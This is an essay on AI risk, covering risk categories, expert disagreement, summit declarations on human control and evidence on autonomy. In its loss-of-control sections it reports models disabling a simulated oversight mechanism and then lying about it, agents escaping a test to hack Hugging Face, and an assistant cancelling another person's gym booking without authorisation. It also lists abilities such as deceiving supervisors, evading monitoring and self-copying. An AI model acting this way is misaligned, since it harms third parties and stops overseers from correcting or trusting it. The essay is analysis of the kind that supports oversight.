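The immediate cause does not clearly separate near-term harms from loss of control. The benefits software and the intruding agent both do something nobody asked for, yet people call the first a near-term harm and the second a warning about loss of control. They differ in how easily people can correct them. An official who spots the software's mistake can fix it without the software resisting, but an agent capable of breaking into computers might also be able to evade its supervisors. In the economy that no longer needs workers, as in other kinds of gradual disempowerment, people could lose control even if every machine works perfectly.

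Evidence is nearly always better for harms that have already happened, so a regulator who acts only on documented victims will put near-term harms first, however large the other harms may be. Multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by the world's population will almost always put extinction first, however poor the guess. A sensible policy has to avoid both habits, and none of the five tests provides a way to do that.

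### The three categories of the Safety Report

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues avoid the question of timing by sorting risks according to how the harm comes about. They use three categories:

- Malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. This covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, in which AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. This covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
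- Systemic risks, which arise when society and the economy use AI very widely. This covers effects on jobs and on personal autonomy.

Loss of control is classed as a malfunction because the focus is on the active kind, in which the system itself undermines control. On this view, a chatbot that invents a legal case and an agent that disables its own monitoring are both malfunctioning, since neither does what the people responsible for it intended, even though the first is an everyday nuisance and the second might in time become a catastrophe.

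Threats to personal autonomy count as systemic risks because they can arise without any malfunction. For example, a chatbot that many people can no longer do without might have no technical fault.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The main drawback is that the categories separate active from passive loss of control, which comes from delegating too much but can leave people just as powerless. A footnote to the section on malfunctions mentions the passive kind and refers readers to the section on autonomy, which only partly covers similar scenarios.

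This makes it easy to overlook that one kind of loss can lead to the other. An engineer who has relied on AI for years may be worse at noticing when it misbehaves. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect weaker decision-making skills to impair oversight in critical sectors, though they consider such wider effects highly speculative for now.

Malicious use also overlaps with loss of control. The paper accepts that somebody could design or instruct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less control over AI. That person would then have caused the malfunction on purpose.

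Neither autonomous weapons nor national independence has its own section among the Safety Report's eight risks. The case of the man who lost his healthcare plan may not be covered either, because the report covers only general-purpose AI, and the software that decides such cases is often a much simpler program built for one task. The terms can also mislead lawyers, because the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that general-purpose models could do. Loss of control would presumably count as a systemic risk under the Act, but the Safety Report classes it as a malfunction.

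### What loss of control would require

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting where using it matters.

To undermine human control, an AI agent that plans repairs for a regional electricity grid would have to carry out long plans despite obstacles, and probably to mislead its supervisors, avoid monitoring and recognise when it is being tested. It might also need to copy itself to other computers, so that switching it off in one place would not be enough. These abilities are defined by what a system does and what follows from it, without assuming that it is conscious or has feelings.

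By the end of 2025, laboratories had found early forms of several capabilities that could contribute to a loss of human control. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. But models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and they tended to lose track of long tasks.

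A system that could undermine control might never do so. The usual reason to expect that it might is misalignment, which can come from ordinary training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The grid agent might similarly learn to keep the number of reported faults low, which would become a problem if it found that it could do this by stopping people from reporting them.

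The setting also depends on how critical the system's surroundings are, what channels it can use to affect the world, such as the internet (its access), and what it may do without asking (its permissions). An agent that only suggests a repair schedule to an engineer can do much less damage than one that can order parts, close power lines and change its own software.

Loss of control would require all three conditions, so people could prevent it by removing any one of them. Restricting permissions is the most straightforward way, because nobody has to understand what the system has learned. But it also makes the agent less useful, and competing companies have good reasons to relax the restrictions.

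### How far experts disagree, and about what

Experts disagree enormously about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find even human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about AI's future abilities, its tendencies and how people will use it, and they give no probability of their own.

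Simple arithmetic shows how far apart reasonable people can end up. Let $A$ stand for the ability to undermine control, $T$ for the tendency to do so and $S$ for a setting that lets it matter. If active loss of control requires all three, then

$$P(\text{loss of control}) \le P(A) \times P(T \mid A) \times P(S \mid A, T),$$

where $P(T \mid A)$ is the probability of the tendency in a world where the ability exists. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 gets an upper limit of about 23 per cent. Someone who prefers 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 gets just under 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary differences at each step can multiply into a 25-fold difference at the end.

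In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Big Technology calls such figures guesswork and the risk "completely unquantifiable". Nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, because there are none. But policymakers who refuse to use any number still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and that decision relies on a rough, unstated estimate.

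In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, and to break each argument into premises. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and recorded which premises conflicted. Where one conflict followed from another, they looked for the underlying conflict.

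On existential risk, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes and 26 per cent about forecasts, compared with the 29 and 11 per cent expected from the premises that speakers used. Values accounted for 11 per cent, less than expected. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

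Similarly, nearly half of the root disagreements in the argument about jobs were about forecasts. But in the argument about companion chatbots, people disagreed more than expected about values and definitions, such as whether an artificial friend can offer real human connection. The sample was too small for this last result to be statistically reliable.

The debate about existential risk has more in common with the debate about jobs than either has with the debate about AI companions, even though critics often present jobs as the practical alternative to existential risk. The usual division between distant catastrophe and present harm therefore doesn't seem to explain why people disagree, since it would lead us to expect the debates about jobs and companions to look alike.

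The study covers guests on one podcast, who do not represent experts, let alone the public, and many of them come from technology. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none invented, but the models may still have misidentified the root disagreement. Koçak and colleagues do not try to decide who is right. Their result is still useful, because new evidence can settle an argument about causes or forecasts more easily than one about values. The last episode they studied dates from March 2026, and a good deal of new evidence arrived that summer.

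### After the incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems could not bring about loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. In July, however, the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, described AI behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as an early warning of loss of control. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI reported later that month that some of its agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the first of several such disclosures that summer.

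None of this was loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because people found out and could still act against the agents. But AI agents have already acted against their operators' wishes. This is evidence about AI's ability and tendency to act this way, but much less about whether people would be unable to regain control.

A smaller case shows how little the old division explains. In Australia, someone asked an AI assistant for a place in a popular gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reportedly cancelled another member's reservation to move its user up the waiting list, without being told to, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). The member who lost the place suffered a fairly minor near-term harm, which the gym could presumably undo in a minute. To a researcher, the case was also an example of a system pursuing its goal by means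 its user had not authorised.

Some sceptics have not changed their minds. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, since most of their predictions have been wrong. Franzen is more worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. This is a good reason not to give volition too much weight, since a company must make the same repairs after an agent breaks into its computers, whether or not the agent wanted anything.

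Some researchers had questioned the division before the incidents. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested ways existing AI could add to existential risks from other sources. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argued that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks.

Different AI harms still need different responses. The man who lost his health plan needs a right of appeal and an official with time to read his case. Research on deceptive agents will not help him, and an appeals office cannot stop an agent that copies itself to another country. Since 2026, asking whether people can still step in and put things right has been a better way to distinguish loss of control from other harms than asking whether the harm lies in the future.

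## Summits and speeches, 2024 to mid-2026

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments warned of "unintended issues of control" without explaining them. In Seoul six months later, ministers explained these issues quite well and planned to work out how much danger would be too much, but they never agreed on an answer. From 2025 on, popes, the UN Secretary-General and groups of scientists spoke most plainly about losing control of AI. Governments at the summits talked more about investment and, by June 2026, about whether Washington could cut off their access to American models.

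### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second AI summit, known as the AI Seoul Summit. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China and Brazil, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the statement.

The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

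This was an advance on Bletchley because engineers can test for it. They can put a model in charge of a simulated company network, give it information that a newer model will soon replace it, and see whether it copies itself to another server. The ministers also named both the capability to undermine human control and the propensity to do so, which are two of the three things that loss of control would require.

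However, the wording covers only AI that escapes its overseers, not passive loss of control, in which the overseers stop paying attention. The ministers included "meaningful human oversight" among their principles but didn't explain what would make it meaningful.

The ministers also wanted capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that are meant to trigger an agreed action when a model reaches them. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was more cautious. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could meet this commitment by taking part in discussions, without adopting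 any thresholds.

To agree on a threshold for self-copying, governments would have had to settle how reliably a model must copy itself (once in 50 attempts, for example, or every time), who runs the test, and whether the model's safeguards are on during it. Most importantly, they would have had to agree on what a company must do when its model reaches the threshold, which the ministers' plan did not cover.

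The day before, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, had made a firmer promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, publish them before the French summit, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In the Seoul leaders' declaration, heads of government "welcome" a plan for scientific cooperation but only "note" these commitments, which in diplomatic language means little more than acknowledging that they exist.

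### Pope Francis at the G7, June 2024

Three weeks later, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He read only part of his speech aloud because of time limits, according to the US Catholic bishops' conference report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but the full text went into the official record.

In the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, while a person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom and a sense of what is at stake for others. Humanity would have no hope, he said, if people lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to "depend on the choices of machines". He wanted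 to protect a space for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs".

Francis's main example was a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner can serve a sentence at home. It predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, but also details such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago might count against the prisoner. Francis feared that the judge would end up "de facto delegating to a machine the last word" about somebody's future, even though people develop and can surprise us.

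Francis thinks a prisoner deserves an answer from someone who can weigh his life as a whole, so he would presumably still want a person to decide if the program made fewer mistakes than the judge. Because his case mostly doesn't rest on accuracy, it is less vulnerable to the objection that judges also rely on crude categories and that some prisoners would do better with a program that at least treats everyone alike. Readers who care only about the number of mistakes will disagree with him, and better data is unlikely to change their minds or his.

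Francis was less consistent about what AI is. He called it "above all else a tool", whose benefits and harms depend on how people use it. But he also said that the use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", partly because programs would soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. To account for this, he described AI as a distinct kind of tool that can adapt to its task and make choices independently of its user.

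He was less convincing when he said that generative AI searches data for information and rearranges it without developing anything new. Language models normally produce text from patterns they have learned, and they can combine ideas in ways that appear in none of their sources. His point about judges does not depend on his description of the technology, but his worry that pupils would repeat accepted notions partly does.

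Francis also asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In their communiqué, G7 leaders made more practical promises about AI, including an action plan on its use at work.

### The Global Digital Compact, September 2024

On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. They recognised the need to ensure human oversight of technology, and promised an approach to new technologies with "effective human oversight" from design to decommissioning.

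This group of countries was much larger than the one in Seoul and included China and Russia, but its commitment was vaguer. The governments did not describe AI evading oversight or say who should oversee it.

Governments fought hardest in the negotiations over their independence from one another, even though the text was about technology. More than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. At the opening of the summit, Russia, supported by Belarus, North Korea and others, proposed a late amendment to the Pact to keep the UN out of matters that states regard as their own business. African countries led a move to set the amendment aside, and most members agreed.

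Its most concrete result was a decision to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, though the details took another eleven months to settle.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract investors. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the main declaration, which aimed to make AI accessible, sustainable and good for jobs, and to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety but did not repeat Seoul's warning about models that evade human oversight. The phrase "human control" appeared in a separate declaration on weapons, which fewer countries joined.

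The United States and Britain did not sign the main declaration. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The British government, which had hosted the first summit, gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing the third summit's declaration. It complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Some critics suspected that Britain just wanted to stay close to Washington, which the government denied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the third summit a missed opportunity because he thought AI was advancing faster than governments were responding.

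The proposals on thresholds were also due in Paris, but the declaration set no shared thresholds, and neither did any later summit. That left only the thresholds companies set for themselves. The International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks contain thresholds, including some for AI that could undermine human control, and a few companies have specified which safeguards each threshold triggers.

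But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision is understandable, since a company gains little by holding back alone, but shared thresholds were supposed to solve that problem.

The EU went somewhat further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess risks including loss of control. But companies still define their own risk levels, which they must justify to the EU's AI Office. So the thresholds promised in Seoul exist in a sense, but companies chose them, they vary by company, and governments outside the EU mostly have no say in them.

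### Two popes on dependence

Two weeks before the Paris summit, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. It expands on Francis's distinction, arguing that human intelligence involves a body, relationships and a search for truth, whereas AI performs tasks. It also argues that because AI cannot be a moral agent, the people who design and use it remain responsible for what it does and must be able to explain their decisions.

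*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, warns of several threats to independence: a few powerful companies could control the main applications of AI, people could come to rely on it for companionship, and skilled workers could have to adapt to the speed of machines. Its passage on weapons mentions some researchers' concern that AI poses an "existential risk". The note also warns, in a discussion of idolatry, that people who treat AI as something greater than themselves may end up enslaved to their own work. That threat is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a rebellion by machines.

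Pope Leo XIV succeeded Francis in May 2025. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. He said AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. In a January 2026 message, he urged people not to give up the effort of thinking for themselves, because he feared that doing so would weaken their mental and emotional abilities.

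That May, Leo called for robust regulation of AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) presents his call as one sign of European distrust of American technology companies. It may partly have been that, but Leo, who was born in Chicago, had been talking about work and human dignity from the start.

Popes can raise questions that diplomats tend to leave out, such as whether people should want to hand over a decision at all. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities would not protect someone who gives up thinking because it is tiring. However, a pope cannot write regulations for AI companies, and Catholics are free to disagree with much of what he says about technology.

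### A panel that may not prescribe, August 2025

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled, without a vote, the details of the two bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) covers the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others.

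The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country or organisation, so American companies or Chinese universities cannot dominate it. Members must disclose financial and other interests that could bias them. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", an approach climate scientists have used for decades. For example, they can tell governments that AI models are getting better at evading oversight, but they cannot recommend that a company stop training one.

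The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Governments set its topics, which include computing capacity, open-source software, and the transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. "Robust" is perhaps stronger than the Compact's "effective", but oversight is now one of several topics to discuss. Both bodies must exclude military AI, so they cannot examine some of the decisions that people most fear handing to machines.

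They also have little money of their own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and invited voluntary contributions, which must be public. It can reconsider the whole arrangement in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027.

The panel may not make recommendations, which probably helped 193 governments accept it even though it might tell them things they don't want to hear. It could give countries without a testing institute an account of AI's risks that does not come from the companies selling them the technology. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members and the United States voted against.

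### Red lines and the Security Council, September 2025

In September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures had signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. They warned that exerting "meaningful human control" over AI would become increasingly difficult in the coming years. They asked governments to agree on international limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

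A company that reaches a threshold may continue once it has added safeguards, but nobody may cross a red line. The organisers left governments to decide the exact lines but offered examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, and others concern what AI does itself, such as copying itself without permission. One example would prohibit any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over it. Read strictly, this could rule out powerful models that anyone may download, since nobody can switch off every copy.

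The call for enforcement was the proposal's most ambitious part and the hardest to carry out in fifteen months. Inspectors would have to tell whether an AI model might copy files to another server against its operators' wishes, inside data centres that companies guard closely. Supporters can point out that governments have agreed to ban whole classes of weapons, including biological ones, despite distrusting each other. But an AI model that can copy files to another server has many more legitimate uses than a biological weapon.

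Two days after the launch, on 24 September, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. He compared today's AI to a tiger cub, an image he took from Hinton, and said it might grow up to devour people or become a friend, depending on how it was raised. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". In 2023 he had passed on warnings from AI's creators about existential risk. This time he asked for human control over the use of force, common rules, and help for countries with little AI capacity.

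Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, said that the United States completely rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He was objecting to control by other governments and officials, not defending AI that nobody controls. Someone can consistently want firm human control of AI and reject any foreign role in it. This makes it hard to turn a phrase like "human control" into an agreement, even among people who use it sincerely. The debate ended without a resolution.

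### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and devoted most of it to what AI could do for poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the closing declaration. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, emphasized voluntary measures, and put much of their effort into access to computing power, skills and tools. India won the support of the United States and Britain, which had not signed France's declaration, by asking for very little that could bind anyone.

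Several speakers were more direct than the declaration. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that AI should have an open sky while people kept command of it, and compared it to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but lets the driver choose where to go. The comparison works less well for an AI agent that can also act on its own suggestions.

Guterres said the aim was to make human control a technical reality rather than a slogan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that concentrating the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin, and Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. These statements did not change the declaration. It was reasonable for countries where most people had barely used AI to want more of it first, but using more could also make them more dependent on foreign suppliers, a problem that preoccupied the G7 four months later.

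### The G7 in Évian, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 met in the French Alps, the Trump administration cited an unspecified national security concern and ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chan, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic gave no advance notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

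In this case human control conflicted with national independence, because when a government used its power to stop an AI system, customers in Lyon or Toronto lost access to it. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that countries cut off like this "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

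The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch on 17 June. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries. The lunch was closed to reporters, so accounts of it depend on participants and on excerpts that OpenAI released. People familiar with the talks said that nobody directly mentioned the order against Anthropic, according to Sky News' *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026).

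Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", in excerpts quoted by The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), he added that "no single lab should be making the decisions". He proposed an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, give impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks, and help countries cooperate.

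All three executives thought that governments had little time. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything within one to two years. Hassabis spoke of three to five years, and Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in another year or two. They agreed much less about what governments should do:

- Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to advanced AI and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. He also urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".
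- Hassabis suggested a technical standards body, led by the United States and supported by the leading companies, which could update its standards every quarter.
- Altman said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty" and let everyone on Earth decide how to use the technology.

Sky News reports this as a sharp disagreement, whereas Axios emphasises that all three wanted democracies to work together and keep their lead in AI. Both can be right, since people who agree that democracies should lead may still disagree about how many others can use the AI those democracies build.

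Altman also warned of a threat "more insidious than the technical risks", that the real dangers of AI would become an excuse for "concentrating power in the hands of the few". This serious concern applies to Amodei's coalition as well as to a dictator. If only approved governments and companies may use the best models, the public has to trust them. But under Altman's alternative, the more widely people can use a dangerous capability, the more important it is that the guardrails work. In the reported remarks, he did not say who would decide whether they did.

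Some observers doubted that the executives were giving anything up. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* describes them as "sovereigns of intelligence" who presented themselves as indispensable partners, but treats their wish to avoid different rules in every country as a legitimate business concern. The advice in its title is sound, because a company that sincerely says it does not want to decide alone should accept a body that can overrule it. The forum Altman outlined would set standards and analyse risks, but in the remarks that became public he did not give it the power to stop a release.

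Altman also reminded the leaders that OpenAI was an American company, "governed by the laws of the United States", though he said it appreciated the sovereignty of the democratic nations in the room. This was a difficulty for most of those present, because if they took his advice and refused to leave decisions to his company, many of those decisions would pass to Washington.

According to reports, the executives warned mainly about cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear weapons and war, and barely mentioned jobs or inequality. Most of their warnings were about the wrong people controlling AI, and the leaders responded to that version of the problem. Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, spoke about the public, another group missing from the lunch. He argued that governments had to protect children and free speech while advancing AI, or "we will lose the consent of the public".

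Macron told the press afterwards that better regulation should keep frontier models "from falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" or of people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. According to Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, the leaders adopted nine statements on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, including one on children's safety online but none devoted to AI. Macron announced a platform on which democracies would develop common standards, and a ministerial meeting in September to finish the work.

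The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has a paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including for jobs and the financial sector, and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information. They did not mention human control or oversight there. Bitter also quotes the leaders as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. These would help detect models that evade oversight, though the leaders would first have to agree to look for that.

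Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit if Europe used the best models. The scheme would give America's allies access but not independence, because whoever chooses the trusted partners can also remove them.

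Trump and senior members of his government also discussed a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This was probably consistent with Kratsios's two earlier rejections of global governance, because Washington had objected to international bodies controlling AI and would lead this effort itself. China had no part in the plan, although many of the warnings about AI concerned dangers that would cross the borders of democracies.

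### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Unlike the lunch in Évian, it was open to all UN members, so a small country had the same right to speak about human oversight as the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

The UN Dialogue had limited power to act on these threats. Under the General Assembly resolution, the UN Scientific Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so none has to accept it. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, are to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities. The resolution allowed nearly two years between creating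 the Dialogue and seeking even a non-binding agreement through it. Amodei estimated in Évian that AI might be better than humans at everything by then.

### How the wording changed

After Seoul, the wording on human control grew stronger in speeches and petitions, which did not require anyone else's agreement, but it mostly became vaguer or disappeared in texts that many governments had to approve. The table takes Bletchley's "issues of control" as its starting point.

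| Text or speech | Wording on human control or autonomy | Change | Any binding duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Severe risk from AI able or inclined "to evade human oversight" | Stronger: names behaviour that people can test for | No |
| Pope Francis at the G7, June 2024, Vatican text | "Proper human control"; people must not "depend on the choices of machines" | Stronger and wider: includes personal autonomy | No |
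| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "Effective human oversight" of new technologies | Weaker than Seoul, but many more countries | No |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | People stay responsible for what AI does and must not become enslaved to it | Strong, mainly on dependence | No |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Human-centred and trustworthy AI | Seoul's warning vanished | No |
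| UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | "Robust human oversight" | Returned, as a topic for discussion | No duty for companies or states to oversee AI |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" is becoming harder to keep | Strongest demand: enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | No; it asks governments to create one |
| Guterres at the Security Council, September 2025 | "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" | Strong, especially on the use of force | No |
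| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | Weak: Seoul's warning did not return | No |
| G7 growth statement, June 2026 | None; finance, jobs and cybersecurity instead | Vanished | No |
| Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | "Robust human oversight", from the 2025 resolution | Unchanged: still a topic for discussion | No |

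## Evidence on whether AI weakens personal autonomy

Pope Leo XIV warned in January 2026 that people who stop thinking for themselves may weaken their mental abilities. Researchers can test this claim by studying whether doctors who work with AI get worse at working without it. They can also study whether people who confide in a chatbot see less of their friends, but they cannot run a similar experiment on whether humanity will lose control of a future AI system.

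Expert bodies that advise governments have collected studies on this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, classes risks to human autonomy as systemic and devotes a section to them. It cites some evidence of harm to people's skills, judgement and emotional independence, but most of that evidence comes from short studies, and little of it covers how people change over years.

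### Three dimensions of autonomy

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that consists of authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having one's own values and motives, rather than ones that result from manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation.

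In *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014), the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie argues that people's autonomy depends partly on their relationships and their place in society. She divides autonomy into self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation, and a person can have one without the others.

Self-determination is the freedom and opportunity to make important choices about one's life and act on them. A tenant who struggles to read can ask a chatbot to explain his contract and may learn that he has a right to stay in his flat. If another landlord's screening software later rejects him because of a mistake in his file, he has fewer homes to choose from, even if he can reason clearly about his options.

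Self-governance is having the skills and self-knowledge to make decisions that fit one's own values. A nurse considering becoming a teacher might ask a chatbot for the best objections to her plan, and understand better what she wants. She could also ask it to decide for her. If she lets it make her decisions for years, she may get out of practice at deciding. And if the chatbot's owner earns a commission from training colleges, the decision to become a teacher may not really be hers.

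Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to make decisions and able to answer for them. It takes some self-respect and is harder when other people don't take one's reasons seriously. Rehearsing with a chatbot might give a patient the confidence to tell a surgeon that she doesn't want an operation. But someone who writes well may lose the confidence to email his sister without having a chatbot check the text first.

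Competence and authenticity roughly correspond to self-governance, and agency is close to self-determination. Self-authorisation has no close counterpart in the Safety Report. This gap matters because people may stop trusting their own judgement well before it gets worse, and researchers who only measure skills would miss that loss of trust.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to miss problems because a machine did not flag them, or to follow advice that they could have recognised as wrong. Researchers had already observed both mistakes in aviation systems that did not use AI. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Checking also takes effort, and Bengio and colleagues report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

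Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggested answers labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also missed more mistakes, but the researchers could not randomly assign opinions, so some other difference between participants may explain this.

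An office could easily create the same problem by accident. If clerks have to fill in a form every time they disagree with the software, they will probably disagree less often. But annotation is a low-stakes task, and annotators never meet the people their answers affect, so professionals might be more careful.

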